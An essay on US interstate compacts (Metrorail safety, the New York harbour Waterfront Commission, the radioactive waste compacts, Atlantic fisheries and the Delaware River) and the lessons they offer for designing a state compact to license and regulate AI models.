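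For example, the commission approved automatic train operation, in which software drives the trains, one line at a time, starting with the Red Line in 2024. Trains then began to overshoot station platforms much more often, which could make it harder for passengers to leave a train in an emergency. The commission required fixes, and before it approved automatic operation for the Green and Yellow lines, it verified that Metro was making substantial efforts to reduce the overruns. Those lines had fewer overruns than the Red Line had at first, but the number rose again when the remaining lines switched over in 2025.

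The review before approval did not prevent this problem, but introducing the software one rail line at a time gave Metro a chance to work on it before the whole system depended on the software. An AI commission could likewise approve a model for a limited group of users first and review its record before a wider release. The pace would have to be much faster, however. The Metrorail commission selected Metro's next series of railcars for review in 2022, and Metro was still finishing the design in spring 2026.

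### Why stopping a train is easier

Metro's trains run on about 129 miles of track, all of it inside the three member jurisdictions, so an inspector can see whether a car is still in service. An AI model, however, can run in a data centre in a state outside the compact while people in every member state use it. If the developer has published the model's weights, other people can keep running copies after the developer withdraws its own. An AI commission could order a company to stop offering a model to residents of member states, but it would need technical help to check that the company had complied.

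Railway engineers also agree on what to measure. The distance between two 7000-series wheels on the same axle must not exceed 53.375 inches, which a mechanic can check with a gauge. Even so, the two agencies argued for months about how often to inspect the cars and how many could run. AI evaluators have no comparable limit for dangerous behaviour, so if a commission withdrew a model, its developer might not know what it had to prove to get the model back. An AI compact should probably require every stop order to specify the tests a model must pass for the order to be lifted.

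States would also have to form an AI compact without federal pressure, because no federal law requires them to oversee AI developers. By contrast, federal law required the three jurisdictions to have an independent overseer for Metro, and a federal agency filled that role until they created one. Federal penalties also back some interstate fisheries rules.

Metro is a single public agency, and the governments that created the commission also help fund it. Metro pays the commission's fines into an escrow account, then spends the money on safety measures that the commission chooses. This makes sense for a public railway, since an ordinary fine would only take money from its riders and taxpayers. But a fine would hardly deter a private developer that could spend the money on its own safety work. A private developer would also have to consider its shareholders and competitors when deciding whether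 to obey an order or fight it in court.

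## The Waterfront Commission: licensing companies until a state leaves

The Waterfront Commission of New York Harbor regulated private companies by licensing them. For almost 70 years, a contractor needed a licence from the commission to load or unload ships at the Port of New York. The commission closed in July 2023, after the Supreme Court let New Jersey, one of its two member states, leave.

New York and New Jersey created the Waterfront Commission by compact in 1953, two years after they began a joint investigation of organised crime at the port, which spans their border. Under a hiring system called the "shape-up", a boss picked each day's crew from the men who turned up at a pier, and some had to pay to be hired. Stevedores, the contractors that move cargo for shipping lines, used bribes to win contracts and corrupt union officials. Congress consented to the compact in August 1953.

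### Getting and keeping a licence

The U.S. Congress consented to the compact in *Waterfront Commission Compact* (1953), which contains the compact's full text. From December 1953, nobody could work as a stevedore in the port without a licence or hire a stevedore that lacked one. The hiring ban gave shipping lines a reason to check for licences. An AI compact could forbid businesses in member states to use an unlicensed model.

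A corporation's president, secretary and treasurer had to sign a sworn application that named every officer and every shareholder with at least 5 percent of the stock. The commission had to refuse the licence unless it was satisfied that all of them had "good character and integrity". It also had to refuse if any of them had a serious criminal conviction, though it could make an exception after five years of good conduct. Bribing a shipping line's employee or a union official after July 1953 disqualified a company too. Licences initially lasted two years, and a company had to meet the same conditions to renew.

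New York and Illinois collect similar ownership details from large AI developers but have no power to refuse one a license. The waterfront compact created that power in a few sentences. Its character test would help little in judging an AI model, but the compact also put the burden of proof on the applicant. An AI commission would probably want the same rule, since it may be unable to prove that a model is dangerous before anyone has used it.

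The commission could suspend or revoke a licence for fraud, for breaking the compact's rules or for consorting with known criminals for an unlawful purpose. A stevedore could also lose its licence if it failed to keep complete accounts and leave them open to the commission for five years. The rail safety commission had no such leverage when Metro refused to hand over documents for an audit.

Companies had some protection. The commission had to offer a hearing before it refused an application, and a revocation normally took effect 15 days after the company received notice. If waiting would endanger public peace or safety, the commission could suspend the licence before the hearing. The company could challenge the decision in either state's courts, which could pause a suspension or revocation for no more than 30 days. An AI commission could likewise hold a hearing first in ordinary cases and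 suspend a licence immediately in an emergency.

### Policing the port and paying for it

Each governor appointed one of the commission's two members, and both members had to agree before it could act. Its staff could enter any ship or pier in the port and issue subpoenas throughout both states. It had about 70 employees and its own police force, according to *Supreme Court*, a report on the 2023 ruling by the public broadcaster WHYY.

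The commission also licensed pier superintendents, hiring agents and watchmen, and kept a register of dock workers. It could bar people with serious convictions from the register. Employers had to hire through centres that the commission ran, which replaced the shape-up. To give regular workers steadier jobs, the compact required the commission to remove from the register anyone who had worked or looked for work on too few days in the previous six months.

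Employers funded all this through a charge of up to 2 percent of the wages they paid to licensed and registered workers. The commission could suspend or revoke the licence of an employer that didn't pay. Either governor could cut any item in the commission's budget, so either state could limit the commission's work without leaving the compact.

### New Jersey's case for leaving

In 1953, about 70 percent of waterfront employees worked on the New York side. By 2018, New Jersey had more than 80 percent of the work hours and cargo, according to New Jersey figures cited in the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York v. New Jersey* (2023). Because the commission's charge depended on wages, New Jersey employers were probably paying about 80 percent of it by then, while the state still had only one of the two votes.

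Governor Chris Christie signed New Jersey's withdrawal law in January 2018. In New Jersey Revised Statutes' *Findings, declarations* (2023), the legislature declares that the commission had become an obstacle to job growth and had over-regulated businesses to justify its own existence. It also accuses the commission of corruption and of exceeding its powers by dictating the terms of union contracts and making stevedoring companies hire independent inspectors. The law names 20 other agencies with authority at the port, from the Coast Guard to the Bayonne police.

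These findings were not neutral. The port's unions and its shipping association lobbied for the bill, according to the law professor Bernard Bell, who is quoted in *On the Waterfront* (Perlman, 2024), an undergraduate law journal article. Still, cargo had shifted, and a state with most of the port had a fair claim to more than half the control. The complaint about inspectors could easily recur with AI, since Illinois will require developers to hire outside auditors.

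The commission sued the day after Christie signed the law and won in a federal trial court. In 2020, an appeals court threw out the case because of sovereign immunity, which generally protects a state from being sued without its consent. New Jersey gave 90 days' notice of withdrawal in December 2021. New York sued in the Supreme Court two weeks before the exit date, and the justices blocked the withdrawal while they considered the case.

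New Jersey argued that the Waterfront Commission lacked authority even to hire the law firm that wrote its *Amicus Brief* (2022). The commission replied that its participation was authorised, despite the rule that both member states must agree before it acts. Drafters of an AI compact could avoid this dispute by letting its commission hire lawyers without the vote of a state that is trying to leave. The other members would probably still have to bring the suit themselves.

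### Why silence allowed New Jersey to withdraw

The justices unanimously ruled for New Jersey in April 2023. The compact's text did not mention withdrawal, so Justice Brett Kavanaugh turned to the contract law that the two states would have known in 1953. Under its default rule, then as now, either party may end a contract that calls for continuing performance for an indefinite time. The rule applied to the compact because the states had given the commission ongoing authority indefinitely.

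Kavanaugh cited the principle that states do not easily give up their sovereignty, especially the power to protect people and property within their borders. Both states also agreed that they had never intended the commission to last forever. He reasoned that it would make little sense to read the compact as giving each state a perpetual veto over the other's departure.

New York's best argument was that the compact required both legislatures to agree to any amendment. If New Jersey could not change one clause alone, it seems strange that it could end the whole agreement alone. The federal trial court had accepted this argument in the commission's earlier suit. Kavanaugh answered briefly that withdrawal is not an amendment. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* (2022), which supported New Jersey, explains more fully that an amendment changes the states'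 future obligations, while withdrawal ends those obligations and restores the position before the compact.

That distinction is sound, because an amendment by New Jersey alone could have held New York to terms it never accepted. It is less reassuring in a two-member compact, where one state's exit also deprives the other of the commission. But as the Department of Justice also pointed out, either state could already block the commission's work from inside, so requiring New Jersey to stay would not have made it cooperate.

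New York also argued that before 1953 states understood compacts without a withdrawal clause to be permanent. But many of its examples dealt with boundaries or water. The federal government had also told the Court in *Dyer*, the Ohio River case, that a state could leave a compact requiring it to keep exercising its powers indefinitely. And the Snake River Compact of 1950 expressly ruled out unilateral withdrawal, which would have been unnecessary if leaving out a withdrawal clause had the same effect.

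The Court limited its rule to compacts that say nothing about unilateral withdrawal and only require states to keep performing indefinitely. The rule does not apply to compacts that set boundaries, divide water rights or otherwise transfer property interests. An AI compact that created a regulator but had no exit clause would almost certainly fall within the rule, even if Congress consented to it. Congress's consent made the waterfront compact federal law, so New Jersey could not contradict it while a member, but the state could still leave.

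### Two regulators for one harbour

New Jersey Business Magazine's *State Police Assumes Control of NJ Port from Waterfront Commission* reports that the two states spent the three months after the ruling arranging the handover. The New Jersey State Police took over on the New Jersey side on 17 July 2023. Although the withdrawal law had criticised the commission, most of the commission's rules were still in force almost two years later, according to the State Police's *Waterfront Interim Regulatory Guidance Document* (2025). A stevedore still needs a licence, and the police kept charging employers 1.5 percent of payroll.

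New York kept licensing too. Its 2024 legislation placed a New York Waterfront Commission within the state's executive branch, and the governor appoints its single commissioner (New York Executive Law, *New York waterfront commission established*, 2024). The state budgeted $5 million for a staff of 32, most of them in law enforcement (The Maritime Executive, *New York Approves New Port Commission to Fight Organized Crime*). The licence conditions closely follow the compact's, and the charge on employers can still reach 2 percent. New York justified the new body by declaring that organised crime remained a significant threat, particularly in the port (New York Executive Law, *Legislative findings and declarations*, 2024).

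Companies and workers therefore still needed licences after the compact ended. A stevedore that operates on both sides of the harbour now needs a licence from each state and answers to two regulators. New York had warned in its *Bill of Complaint* (2022) that withdrawal would cause it irreparable harm by weakening oversight of the port. Both states kept their powers over the docks, but neither successor has the old commission's authority to use its own subpoenas to follow an investigation across the harbour.

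Each state can now also change its rules alone. The New Jersey Legislature's *P.L. 1997, Chapter 285* (1998) extended stevedore licences from three years to five, but the change could not take effect until New York passed a similar law. The New Jersey Legislature's *An Act concerning waterfront workers and amending P.L.2017, c.324* (2025), a bill to revise the state's port law, needed no matching law from New York. A New Jersey Senate committee amended the bill in December 2025.

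### Exit terms for an AI compact

States can write almost any exit rule they can agree on, and the U.S. Supreme Court has listed several examples. The Port Authority's compact allowed either state to withdraw within two years of its formation. The Delaware River Basin Compact lets a state end it alone only after 100 years, and the Snake River Compact can end only if both legislatures and Congress agree. An AI compact could have a less restrictive exit rule than any of these and still prevent a state from leaving suddenly.

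A year's notice would be a sensible minimum. New Jersey's law allowed only 90 days, and the transition probably went smoothly in part because the lawsuits had given both states years to prepare. In a year, a departing state could hire its own evaluators or pass its own reporting law, and the remaining members could revise the commission's budget. Without congressional consent, though, a notice period would carry some legal risk under *U.S. Steel*.

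Some obligations should continue after the notice period ends. New Jersey decided by itself how to divide the waterfront commission. In its law, the state claimed the funds "applicable" to New Jersey and accepted liabilities "applicable only" to it, which does not settle who pays debts the two states owed jointly. An AI compact could specify each state's share of such debts in advance. It could also require a former member to keep developers' incident reports and test results confidential and to continue cooperating with investigations already under way. If the former member refused, the other states could sue it in the Supreme Court.

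Licences and safety orders need separate treatment because they bind companies. New Jersey honoured the old commission's licences until they expired and let pending applicants keep their original filing dates. An AI compact could require the same. It should also keep an order against a dangerous model in force in the departing state until that state's own regulator has reviewed the order. Otherwise a developer could gain access to millions of users simply because the state had left the compact.

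California's departure would be the hardest case, because developers are concentrated there. The commission might lose its power to inspect their offices or enforce subpoenas in the state, much as New York lost its share of control over the New Jersey docks. But the remaining members could still refuse to let a developer offer an unlicensed model to their residents, wherever its offices were, and could require access to its records as a condition of the licence. This would work best if the remaining states had too many customers for a developer to give up.

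California might leave for the same reason as New Jersey, if its companies paid most of the fees and complained that the commission was driving jobs out of the state. Equal voting would make that grievance worse. California might also leave because it wanted stricter rules than the other members would accept. Letting members exceed the commission's standards would remove that second reason but make the rules less uniform. The compact should provide for the commission to continue after one member leaves, as the insurance commission did after South Carolina's exit.

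A longer lock-in would reassure the states that stay, and perhaps the evaluators the commission needs to recruit. Other interstate agencies supported New York in the *Brief of Compact Entities as Amici Curiae in Support of Plaintiff* (2022). But a longer lock-in would also discourage legislatures from joining. The Federalist Society's *Can a state surrender some of its sovereignty?*, an opinion piece written before the ruling, objects to handing police powers indefinitely to an unelected body. That objection would carry more weight for AI, because legislators would be making a long commitment about a technology that changes every few months. Even a generous exit clause has risks. North Carolina left a radioactive waste compact after the other members had chosen it to host their disposal site.

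A compact could give unhappy members a way to seek changes before they leave. The waterfront commission had to report every year on whether its licensing was still necessary, but it was judging its own work. An outside review every few years would be more credible, especially if members could then drop requirements that no longer served a purpose. Such reviews, combined with the right to leave on a year's notice, would probably attract more states than a long lock-in. They would also avoid holding in the compact a state that had stopped enforcing the commission's decisions.

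## The radioactive waste compacts: when a member does not perform

New Jersey left a compact that had regulated its port for decades. The compacts on low-level radioactive waste mostly failed much earlier, because members did not build the disposal sites they had agreed to build. North Carolina and Nebraska were supposed to host sites but abandoned the work after others had spent tens of millions of dollars on it. Nebraska had to pay about $146 million, while North Carolina won its case in the Supreme Court.

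### Why Congress wanted compacts

Low-level radioactive waste includes medical fluids, luminous watch dials and protective clothing from nuclear power plants. Some of it must be kept away from people for hundreds of years. Six commercial disposal sites opened between 1962 and 1971, but by 1979 only those in Nevada, Washington and South Carolina still operated. That year the Nevada and Washington sites closed temporarily, and South Carolina's governor halved the amount the state's Barnwell site would accept. The U.S. Supreme Court's *New York v. United States* (1992) recounts how Congress responded.

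A 1980 law made each state responsible for the radioactive waste produced within its borders and encouraged states to share regional disposal sites. Starting in 1986, members of a compact approved by Congress could refuse waste from other states. The law set no penalties for states that did nothing. By 1985, the only compacts with working sites were those formed around the three sites that already existed, and the 31 states outside those compacts were about to lose guaranteed access to a disposal site.

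Congress amended the law in 1985, largely on a plan from the National Governors' Association. The three states with sites would accept everyone's waste through 1992, for a surcharge that rose from $10 to $40 per cubic foot. The other states would use the time to develop their own sites. Each had to join a compact or plan its own site by July 1986. Compacts without a site had to choose a host state by 1988. By 1990, they had to apply for a licence, or their governors had to certify that they could handle their waste after 1992. The law contained three incentives:

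- states that met the deadlines shared a quarter of the surcharges;
- states that missed them could pay up to four times the normal surcharge and then lose access to the existing sites;
- a state that could not dispose of its waste by 1996 had to take ownership of it if the producer asked, and was liable for damage caused by any delay.

By 1992, Congress had approved nine compacts covering 42 states, and all six compacts without a site had met the first three deadlines. But a state could meet those deadlines with laws, plans and paperwork. Only two new sites have opened in more than 40 years, and only one of them came from a compact. That site, in Andrews County, Texas, began accepting waste in 2012. A private company opened the other at Clive, Utah, outside the host-state system.

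### What Congress may not order

New York did not join a compact. It decided to build its own site and identified five possible locations in Allegany and Cortland counties, where residents objected. In 1990, the state and both counties sued the federal government, arguing that the 1985 law violated the state's sovereignty.

The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the first two incentives and struck down the third. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that Congress may attach conditions to federal money. It may also let states choose between regulating to federal standards and leaving their waste producers to face federal rules, which in this case could bar those producers from other states' sites. But Congress could not order states to take ownership of private companies' waste or to regulate it, so it could not force them to choose between the two.

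O'Connor's rule is that Congress may regulate people and companies directly but may not command a state to regulate them. If it could, voters might blame state officials for a decision Congress made. She suspected that both federal and state officials would welcome that confusion when the decision was where to put radioactive waste.

Justice White, who had also dissented in the tax compact case, objected that the states had negotiated the bargain themselves and asked Congress to ratify it. New York's officials had supported the law, and the state's waste producers had used the extra years of access. O'Connor replied that state officials cannot consent to give Congress a power the Constitution withholds. White's complaint about fairness is hard to dismiss, but O'Connor's answer protects voters from a deal their officials should not have been able to make.

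The ruling limits Congress's power to give orders to states but does not restrict the promises states make to one another. O'Connor noted that New York had never joined a waste compact, so she did not decide what membership might have implied. Under her rule, Congress could not order California to set up an office to evaluate AI models, but California could agree to do so in a compact with other states.

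### North Carolina stops work

The Southeast compact had eight members, which could at first use the Barnwell site. The members were to take turns as host. In September 1986 the compact's commission chose North Carolina to go next. The compact required a host to "take appropriate steps" to get a licence for its site.

In 1989, licensing was estimated to take two years and cost about $21 million. By December 1996, the cost estimate had reached about $140 million, and the licence was projected for August 2000. The compact did not make the commission responsible for these costs, but the commission gave North Carolina almost $80 million, largely from fees charged at Barnwell. The state spent another $34 million. When South Carolina withdrew from the compact in July 1995, the commission lost its income from Barnwell. It stopped paying North Carolina in December 1997, and the state began shutting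 the project down later that month.

In June 1999, Florida and Tennessee asked the commission to penalise North Carolina, which left the compact a month later. The commission ordered the state to repay the money with interest, pay another $10 million for lost future income and cover legal fees. When North Carolina refused, the commission tried to sue alone in the Supreme Court. The Court declined to hear the case, so four member states had to join the commission in bringing a new one.

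In *Alabama v. North Carolina* (2010), all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the commission could not impose money penalties on a member. The compact allowed "sanctions", but the only examples it gave were suspending a member's rights and revoking its membership. Justice Antonin Scalia noted that Congress had approved three other waste compacts at the same time that expressly allowed money penalties. The Court also refused to defer to the commission's finding that North Carolina had broken the compact, because the text did not make the commission the sole judge of such disputes.

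The four states could still have won damages by proving to the Court that North Carolina had breached the compact, but the justices found no breach, by seven votes to two. Scalia reasoned that an "appropriate" step is not the same as a necessary one. The members had shared the cost from the start, so North Carolina did not have to continue without outside money.

Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts, compared North Carolina to a builder who promises to take appropriate steps to finish a house and then does nothing. Running out of money would not normally excuse the builder. He also argued that the host must be responsible for the cost of a site because the commission was not. Scalia answered that perhaps nobody was responsible, and that the site depended on voluntary funding.

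Breyer's reading better explains why the members would agree to take turns at an expensive and unpopular job. But the drafters could have prevented the argument by stating who would pay. Some other waste compacts of the time expressly made the host responsible for developing its site on schedule.

The states also argued that North Carolina had acted in bad faith by leaving after it had accepted $80 million. Ordinary contracts carry an implied duty of good faith, but the U.S. Supreme Court said it could not add one to a compact approved by Congress, because such a compact is also a federal statute. Justices Anthony Kennedy and Sonia Sotomayor thought this overlooked that a compact is also an agreement, though they agreed that nothing in this compact restricted North Carolina's reasons for leaving. The Court left open three claims that did not rely on the compact, including one that North Carolina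 had been unjustly enriched.

Drafters of an AI compact who ask Congress for consent would therefore need to write the duty of good faith into the text.

### Nebraska takes eight years to refuse

The members of the Central compact were Arkansas, Kansas, Louisiana, Nebraska and Oklahoma. No state volunteered to host a waste site, and in December 1987 the compact's commission chose Nebraska, even though Nebraska voted against it. A company, US Ecology, would build the site, and Nebraska's own agencies would decide whether to license it. US Ecology applied in 1990 for a license for a site in Boyd County.

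The site became an issue in that year's election for governor. Kay Orr, the incumbent, had said Nebraska was unhappy but would keep its commitment. Her opponent, Ben Nelson, promised that a "nuclear dump" was not likely if he won. Nelson won, and some people believe the issue was key to his victory, according to the Lincoln Journal Star.

State reviewers asked roughly 700 questions before they would start on the application, and four more rounds of questions expanded it from about 4,000 pages to 30,000. Nebraska law made the applicant pay for the review, though the state controlled how long it took. Most of the money came from power companies in the region, which produced radioactive waste and had paid the commission in advance for disposal.

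Nebraska's technical findings were mostly favourable. In October 1997, its draft safety evaluation accepted US Ecology's material in 123 of 152 areas, according to the Central Interstate Low-Level Radioactive Waste Commission's *2005 2006 Annual Report* (2006). Another study for the state assumed that the ground under the site was completely saturated, but still estimated that the most exposed person would receive a fifth of the permitted radiation dose. The state refused the licence in December 1998 anyway, mainly because of groundwater and doubts about US Ecology's finances.

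The power companies sued, and the commission joined them. In *Entergy Arkansas, Inc. v. Nebraska*, an early ruling in the case, Judge Kopf wrote that the "defendants took eight years to say 'no'." After an eight-week trial in 2002, he found that the state's reasons were pretexts and that it had refused the licence in order to keep Nelson's campaign promise. According to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Nebraska plans to appeal ruling on nuclear dump*, he said he could not "conceive of a stronger case of bad faith". He awarded the commission $151.4 million, of which about $97 million was for wasted money and work and the rest was mostly interest.

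A federal appeals court upheld the award in *Entergy Arkansas, Inc. v. State of Nebraska* (Murphy, 2004). Nebraska asked the Supreme Court to take the case, but an assessment presented in the Nebraska Legislature rated the chances of reversal as "not good". The state settled that August for about $141 million plus interest and paid the commission $145.8 million a year later. The settlement released Nebraska from its duty to host a site.

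### Why the two cases ended differently

The Central compact gave each member "the right to rely on the good faith performance" of the others. It also required a host state to process licence applications within a reasonable time and the commission to make members perform their duties. The Southeast compact had no good-faith clause, and its host state only had to take "appropriate" steps.

The Central commission could also sue in its own name. Nebraska claimed sovereign immunity, but the appeals court held that the state had waived it by joining a compact that gave the commission the power to sue. The trial court had relied more on Congress's power to attach enforcement conditions to a compact, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's digest of the ruling, *Entergy Arkansas, Inc. v. Nebraska* (1999). An AI compact without congressional consent could rely only on the waiver, so its drafters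 should state the waiver explicitly.

The evidence in the two states' cases was also very different. North Carolina stopped openly when the outside money ran out, preserved its site and records for a possible restart, and kept talking to the other members. Nebraska's own files undermined its case. In July 1998, a consultant wrote that officials had concluded they must draft the decision first and "then find the technical support". A reviewer warned the head of the state's environmental agency that the refusal was technically unsupportable, and the agency head replied that it was about "regulatory interpretation", not health and safety. Nebraska had also filed six lawsuits against the commission between 1993 and 1997. It lost five and settled the other.

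The exit rules differed too, though they did not decide either case. North Carolina could leave at once by repealing the compact. The Southeast members had tightened their exit rule in 1989, but the new limit depended on the second site opening, which never happened. Nebraska's withdrawal took five years, and the compact kept it liable for anything it had done before then.

Nebraska's payment settled a court's award of damages for breach. It was not a penalty imposed by the commission, although the Central compact allowed the commission to impose money penalties. Murphy cited a case in which the Supreme Court awarded Kansas money and interest from Colorado under a compact that did not mention remedies. A commission therefore needs express authority to fine a member, but a court may award damages without such authority if the compact sets a clear duty.

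### Money instead of a site

The commission wanted the licence review finished under court supervision. Kopf declined because he had no confidence that the state's staff could become objective again, and because Nebraska was leaving the compact. He also could not put a value on what the other members had lost by not having a site, so he compensated the commission only for what it had spent and the work it had received.

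About $125 million of the settlement went to the power companies and $11.8 million to US Ecology. The Central Interstate Low-Level Radioactive Waste Commission paid $4.2 million on the other four states' claims. It then stopped looking for a site and gave the land in Boyd County to the nearby village of Butte. In 2006, the commission concluded that existing sites elsewhere could take the least hazardous class of waste for at least another 15 to 20 years. Producers could store small amounts of the rest. The shortage of disposal space that was supposed to make states build sites had therefore become tolerable.

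The commission's other remedies achieved even less. In 2003, it voted four to one to revoke Nebraska's membership, but Nebraska had announced four years earlier that it was leaving. The commission also asked the state to hand licensing of the site to the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but Nebraska refused.

Damages would work worse for AI than for radioactive waste. Suppose an AI compact required members to enforce the commission's orders against developers, and one state's attorney general ignored an order to withdraw a dangerous model. The waste commission had records of what it had spent, but the other states in an AI compact would struggle to show any loss if nothing went wrong. If the model caused a catastrophe, a payment years later would do little good.

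Damages also come slowly. Nebraska paid more than six and a half years after it refused the licence, and the ruling on North Carolina came almost 12 and a half years after the state stopped work.

An AI compact would therefore need remedies that do not depend on the state that has failed to act. The compact could let its commission enforce its own orders in that state's courts, as the Metrorail commission can enforce orders against Metro without asking Maryland. It could also set a fixed payment for each day a member failed to perform, so that nobody had to prove a loss. Each state could pay a deposit when it joined, which would make these payments easier to collect. After Nebraska lost at trial, its legislature cut the interest rate the state paid on court judgments.

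Developers would also need protection. The appeals court held that the power companies could not enforce the good-faith clause themselves, even though they had paid most of the costs. Similarly, if a member state dragged out its evaluation of a model, the developer would depend on the commission to act unless the compact gave developers their own right to sue.

Members should also have to give the commission their evaluators' findings and explain any decision that departs from them. The findings of Nebraska's own reviewers were among the strongest evidence against the state. Even with that requirement, bad faith would be harder to prove in an AI compact, since evaluators can honestly disagree about a model.

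### Whether AI creates the same local costs

A waste site serves a whole region, but the people living near it bear most of the worry. Strict AI rules could also concentrate the burden. If a commission kept a valuable model off the market, the developer's home state, most often California, would bear much of the lost income and tax revenue, while people everywhere would benefit from the added safety. A candidate for governor there could campaign against the compact much as Nelson did against the dump.

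The resemblance is limited because no state in the Central compact volunteered to host a waste site, whereas California and New York passed AI safety laws without any compact requiring them to. But those laws mainly require disclosure, and a state that accepts incident reporting might still resist an order that stops its largest company from selling a product. Members are probably less likely to perform stricter duties.

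States also want AI companies within their borders, so a host state would be more likely to fail by being lenient. Nebraska refused a licence that its own reviewers had largely supported, which left an angry applicant with a large bill. If a state approved an unsafe model, the developer would have no reason to sue, and other members might never learn of the problem unless the commission could review approvals as well as refusals.

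The waste compacts were especially fragile because each depended on one state to build a disposal site. An AI compact can avoid much of this risk by having the commission employ the evaluators, so that testing could continue if one state stopped cooperating. The commission's income also needs to survive the loss of a member. The Southeast commission could not keep paying for North Carolina's site after South Carolina left and the commission lost the Barnwell fees. An AI commission that relied on fees California collected from local developers would face the same danger. It would be safer to charge developers, wherever they are based, for access to customers in all the member states.

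## Atlantic fisheries and the Delaware River: compacts with federal backing

Members of the waste compacts waited years for a remedy against a state that did not meet its obligations, and some got nothing. States on the Atlantic coast have a quicker remedy. If a state ignores the catch limits in their joint plan, the federal government can close the fishery in that state's waters. The United States backs the Delaware River compact differently, as a voting member.

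### From advice to a federal penalty

The Atlantic States Marine Fisheries Commission (ASMFC) writes management plans for fish that migrate along the coast. The commission could once only advise, so a state could ignore a plan it disliked. Congress changed this for striped bass in 1984 and for the commission's other coastal species in 1993. Congress found in the *Atlantic Coastal Fisheries Cooperative Management Act* (U.S. Code) that fishing and pollution had severely reduced some stocks and that no single government had exclusive authority over them. A state that cut its catch might have left more fish for boats from neighbouring states.

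Under the 1993 law, the commission adopts a plan and each state writes its own rules to carry it out. If a state doesn't, the commission can find it out of compliance. The commission must then notify the state and the Secretary of Commerce, give its reasons and list exactly what the state must do to comply.

Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary has 30 days to decide whether the state has failed to carry out its responsibility and, if so, whether the missing measures are necessary to conserve the fishery. Before deciding, the Secretary must consider the state's comments, meet its officials if they ask, and seek the views of the commission and the federal fishery councils.

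If both answers are yes, the Secretary declares a moratorium on fishing for that species in the state's waters. The U.S. Code's *Secretarial action* requires the moratorium to start within six months. It ends once the commission withdraws its finding and the Secretary agrees that the state has complied.

The moratorium applies to people who fish, so Congress is not ordering a state legislature to do anything. That probably keeps the 1993 law within the limit that Justice O'Connor set in the 1992 waste case.

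### Omega Protein exceeds the cap

Menhaden are small, oily fish that larger fish eat and industrial fleets catch to make fish meal and oil. The commission's plan capped the industrial catch in the Chesapeake Bay at 51,000 metric tons a year, but Virginia had not put the cap into law. Omega Protein was the only company in the state's industrial fishery, according to Audubon (2019).

The commission had considered finding Virginia out of compliance earlier. According to One Angler's Voyage (2019), a fishing blog, the commission postponed the vote until Omega exceeded the cap, because recent catches had been well below it. On 12 September 2019, Omega announced that it would exceed the cap, which it called "arbitrarily low" and "unscientific".

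It ended up about 15,000 tons over, or nearly 30 percent. Saving Seafood (2020), a fishing industry news site sympathetic to the company in its account, reports that bad weather had kept the boats out of the ocean and that the fish were just inside the bridge-tunnel that marks the edge of the Bay. The same catch would have been legal on the other side.

That October, the commission voted unanimously to find Virginia out of compliance. Virginia's own governor, Ralph Northam, then asked Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross to impose a moratorium on the state, as SeafoodSource's *US Department of Commerce imposes moratorium on Virginia menhaden fishery* reports. Ross agreed in December. ASMFC's *Secretary of Commerce Finds Commonwealth of Virginia Out of Compliance* says the closure would begin on 17 June 2020, about as late as the law allowed. The Chesapeake Bay Foundation's *U.S. Commerce Department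 Takes Action after Virginia Menhaden Limit Exceeded* explains that the delay gave Virginia's legislators time to act.

The moratorium would have covered all menhaden fishing in Virginia's waters, so Omega stood to lose far more than the extra 15,000 tons. It said it would cooperate, according to SeafoodSource's *Omega Protein says it will cooperate on Chesapeake menhaden cap*. Virginia adopted the cap, and in May 2020 the commission withdrew its finding, so the moratorium never took effect.

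The dispute ended about eight months after Omega's announcement. The threat gave Omega a reason to want Virginia to regulate it. An AI developer that might lose a whole market would have the same reason to press its home state to comply. But the federal law did not stop Omega when it announced its plans, and Omega had already caught the extra fish by the time the commission voted. A similar AI law could get a state to comply without stopping the release that caused the dispute.

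Menhaden was also a fairly easy case, since nobody disputed that Omega had exceeded the cap and the governor wanted the state to adopt it. The next case may be harder, because in November 2026 the commission voted to lower the Bay cap from 2027 despite Virginia's opposition (Miller, 2026, *Regulators approve new Chesapeake Bay menhaden limits; Virginia votes against*). *Atlantic regulators slash Chesapeake Bay menhaden catch by a third* (Willis, 2026) puts the cut at 34 percent. If Virginia refuses to adopt the lower cap, the commission can refer the state to the Secretary again.

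### The Secretary sides with New Jersey

Two years before the menhaden case, Ross refused to back the commission. The commission had told states to tighten their limits on recreational fishing for summer flounder in 2017. New Jersey's governor, Chris Christie, asked Ross that March to suspend the limits, and the state adopted its own measures instead. On 1 June, the commission found New Jersey out of compliance (ASMFC (2017)). Representative Frank Pallone of New Jersey then wrote to Ross on the state's behalf.

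The commission's scientists had estimated that New Jersey's plan would let anglers catch nearly 94,000 more fish. Ross accepted that the state had not adopted the required measures but found them "not necessary" for conservation, according to the Federal Register's *Atlantic Coastal Fisheries Cooperative Management Act Provisions; Summer Flounder Fishery* (2017). New Jersey had argued that its own rules would have a similar effect on total removals, which include both the fish anglers keep and those that die after being thrown back.

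The argument was plausible, since a rule that makes anglers throw back more fish can increase the number that die. How Ross reached the decision is more troubling. John Bullard, who ran the federal fisheries office for the region, said it was the first time nobody had asked him for a formal recommendation (Saving Seafood). According to ASMFC, it was also the first time since the 1984 law that a Secretary had not upheld one of the commission's findings.

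The second question is whether a measure is necessary, and a Secretary can refuse on defensible technical grounds by answering no. Refusing on those grounds would be even easier for AI, because the benefit of a model evaluation is harder to estimate than the number of fish a rule will save.

### A federal seat on the Delaware

Delaware, New Jersey, New York and Pennsylvania made their river compact in 1961 with the United States as a fifth party. According to the preamble in the Delaware Code's *Delaware River Basin Compact*, 43 state agencies, 14 interstate agencies and 19 federal agencies had overlapping powers over the basin's water. The four states' existing joint advisory body had recommended a compact that included the federal government.

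The resulting Delaware River Basin Commission has five members: the four governors and a presidential appointee. In 2016, the federal member was a division engineer of the Army Corps of Engineers, according to the Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Delaware River Basin Commission*. Each member has one vote, and most decisions need three votes.

No company, person or government may undertake a project that would substantially affect the basin's water without the commission's prior approval. The commission must approve a project that would not substantially conflict with its comprehensive plan for the river, and it can change or refuse one that would. The applicant can challenge the decision in court, but the Code of Federal Regulations' *Project Review Under Section 3.8 of the Compact* bars substantial construction until the commission has approved the project.

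This is very close to licensing an AI model before release. An AI commission's evaluation standard would take the place of the river plan.

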